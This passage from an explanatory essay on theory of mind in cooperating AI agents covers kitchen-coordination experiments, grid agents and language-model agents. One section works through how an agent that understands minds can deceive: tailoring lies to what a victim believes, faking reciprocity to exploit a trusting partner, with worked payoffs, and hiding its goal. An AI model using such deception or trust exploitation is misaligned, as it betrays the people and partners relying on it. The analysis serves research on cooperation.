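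The Reciprocator is motivated to help because its designers included other players' payoffs in its goal, and it uses its understanding of minds to choose whom to help.

### Cooks in a kitchen

Agents that share a goal still have to work out who does what. *Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a simulated kitchen inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. The agents had to chop food, put it on a plate and deliver it within 100 steps. They could see everything but couldn't communicate.

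In Wang and colleagues' method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent assigns a probability to every possible division of the work, including divisions in which two agents share a task. Quick divisions start with a higher probability. After each step, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

P(division | moves) ∝ P(division) × P(moves | division)

Suppose an agent considers "you chop the lettuce, I chop the tomato" and the reverse equally likely. If the other cook then takes a step that is three times as likely under the first division, the agent raises the probability of that division to 75%. Each agent does its own part of whichever division it thinks most likely.

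The table gives the average number of steps needed over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe.

| Method | How it works | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Delegation** | Informed first guess, updated by watching | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| **Fixed Beliefs** | Same first guess, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| **Uniform Priors** | All divisions equally likely at first, updated by watching | 50.4 | 56.8 |
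| **Divide and Conquer** | Never shares a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| **Greedy** | Picks its own quickest task, ignoring what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, watching the other cook saved only about two steps, while starting with a good guess saved about 15. Watching mattered more with three agents. It also helped when the cooks could assemble a salad in three different orders and the kitchen kept either from doing every task alone. Agents that never updated their guesses sometimes stood facing each other, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

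Wang and colleagues describe the method as inspired by theory of mind, but by the definitions used here it is closer to goal tracking. It identifies which task a movement serves, and since every cook sees the whole kitchen, there are no false beliefs to detect. They also note that the method requires a lot of computation as the number of agents grows, and that conventions can require less. For example, cooks who always move clockwise will seldom collide.

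### Two agents in each other's way

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which an agent can reason about another's beliefs and goals. Two agents started in opposite corners of a nine-cell grid and had to swap places. The shortest route for both ran through the centre, where they would collide and get stuck permanently. Two agents that couldn't reason about each other this way did collide there. When one of them could, it expected the other to take the centre and went around.

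In a second task, both agents knew of one apple and were equally far from it. Two ordinary agents both went for it, and one got nothing. The agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other, searched elsewhere and found another.

The comparison was hardly a fair test of simpler rules. In the first task, the ordinary agents treated each other's next move as random, while the designers told the improved agent the other's goal. An agent that expected others to take the shortest path to their goals would also have gone round the centre, without representing any beliefs. Keeping to the right might have been enough too. Pitliya and colleagues show single runs and leave statistical comparisons to future work.

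They also gave theory of mind to only one agent in each pair. If both had it, each might expect the other to go for the known apple, so neither would eat it. *Adaptive Theory of Mind* reports a related problem in language-model agents.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that agents coordinate worse when they reason about each other to different depths, because one then thinks too much or too little about the other. It proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth of reasoning from past interactions and adjusts its own to fit.

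### The same insight helps a cheat

If an agent knows its partner is wrong about where the crate is, it can correct the mistake, or it can take the crate with somebody else while the partner walks to the wrong place. As with forecasts, which it does depends on its goals.

Agents can start cheating without understanding other minds. In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, creatures that learn to hide food from stronger rivals may at first hold back only because they are anxious about a fight. Weis and colleagues' networks learned extortion from rewards alone. But an agent that understands minds can fit its lies to what each victim already believes and identify which victims won't retaliate.

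Even the Bayesian Reciprocator takes advantage of some partners. It values only agents of its own type, so once it is confident that a partner is an unconditional altruist, it stops helping that partner but keeps accepting the partner's help.

A cheat that understands the Reciprocator can exploit it in turn. In the game of giving and keeping, a patient cheat can fake the Reciprocator's behaviour for a while, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that this behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". The Reciprocator treats each gift as evidence that the giver isn't selfish, and each unprovoked refusal as equally strong evidence that it is. After ten gifts, a cheat can therefore refuse about ten times before the Reciprocator stops giving. Over those 20 rounds the cheat nets 50 (20 gifts worth 3 each, minus the 10 it gave up by giving), compared with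 40 from steady cooperation. The cruder rule that tolerates two defections in ten would stop giving after the third refusal. A Reciprocator could also catch the cheat sooner if its list of types included agents that build up trust to betray it.

### What language models have already read

Experiments with language-model agents can't settle how much of this understanding a machine needs. The agents that reached truces in Anthropic's experiment explained themselves, apologised and asked for a human to decide, and their training text is full of people doing the same. People's understanding of one another shaped that text, and a model may have learned the resulting behaviour without the understanding. The model's cooperation therefore can't show that human-like social cognition is unnecessary, because that cooperation may depend on the social cognition of the people who wrote the text.

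Successful cooperation does not show that a model understands minds. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of language-model agents working together in simulated environments, warns against inferring this from better coordination, from how often an agent mentions its partner, or from accurate predictions of what the partner is doing.

Agents trained from scratch avoid the problem because they learn without any text. Bachrach's, Yang's and Weis's agents were all trained this way, but each learned only a narrow family of games. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single policy on many *Overcooked* kitchens, drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The usual approach is to vary the training partners. Varying the kitchens instead produced agents that worked better with unfamiliar partners and achieved higher cooperation scores with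 people.

This is some of the best evidence that an agent can learn to work with strangers without first learning about people. But the cooks all want the same dish served, so none of them is tempted to cheat, and the task tests coordination more than cooperation. The network may also have learned to track its partners' goals, or something more sophisticated, because we can't tell from good results what it represents.

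We can tell what agents trained from scratch learned from, but their skills are narrow. Language models have broad skills, but they learned them from text full of human examples. An experiment could partly address this problem by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on text without passages about beliefs, intentions and bargaining, and then giving both the same unfamiliar games. Removing those passages would be difficult because so much writing about people contains them.

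### Hard cases for simple mechanisms

An agent that relies on a running score has no record of an unfamiliar partner. It can still start by assuming the partner will help, and give up early if no help comes. In Wang and colleagues' kitchen experiments, agents using Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps on average when paired with agents using other methods. Agents with Fixed Beliefs, which learned nothing about their partners, took 50.0, a difference that could be due to chance. But both kinds of agent knew the recipes in advance. If the task is also new, an agent may not recognise what its partner is doing. For example, a robot that puts down its end of the crate to signal a turn looks the same as one that is leaving.

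A partner can also hide its goal. Suppose it helps to carry the crate but plans to take it to its own store, and the route there is the same as the route to the agreed destination until the last corner. Goal tracking can't distinguish the two plans before that corner. Someone who understands people might notice earlier signs, such as an odd interest in who will be at the destination. A simple way to make the hidden goal matter less is to require a deposit that the partner loses if the crate ends up anywhere else, but this works only for betrayals that somebody foresaw and wrote into the agreement.

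Detecting a false belief is the standard test of theory of mind, but neither the kitchen nor the grid required an agent to do it. A partner that doesn't know the crate has been moved may head for its old spot and seem to have given up on the job. An agent can handle the basic case by recording where the crate was when each partner last had a line of sight to it, and expecting the partner to go there. It will predict wrongly when a partner has heard a rumour about the crate's position or worked it out from other clues. The agent could also announce every move of the crate to keep its partners up to date.

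Norms are harder still when outsiders enforce them. An agent with a table of good and bad labels can withhold help from those who let others down, and the Reciprocator does the same by inference. But suppose a carrier drops its end of the crate to pull a third robot back from a ledge. An agent whose table lists only "deserted a partner" will label the carrier bad. People usually see the exception because they understand why the carrier let go and what the norm is for. A designer can add the exception to the table, but only after thinking of it. The enforcer also loses something by enforcing a norm. Tomasello thinks that people accept this loss as part of a collective commitment to their group's norms, whereas a simple agent would need a reward for it.

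Finally, a partner may need persuading. A guarantee against desertion won't persuade a partner that refuses because it thinks the crate is empty, since it would expect to lose 1 by lifting even if the recruiter came. The recruiter has to find out which belief is causing the refusal. Suppose there are ten possible objections, all equally likely, and the recruiter has an answer to each but can only try them in random order. It will need 5.5 attempts on average, and if each refusal carries a 10% risk that another pair takes the crate, it will lose the crate about 35% of the time. A recruiter that could infer its partner's objection would give the right answer at once. But one that asked "why not?" after the first refusal, and got an honest reply, would lose the crate only 9% of the time.
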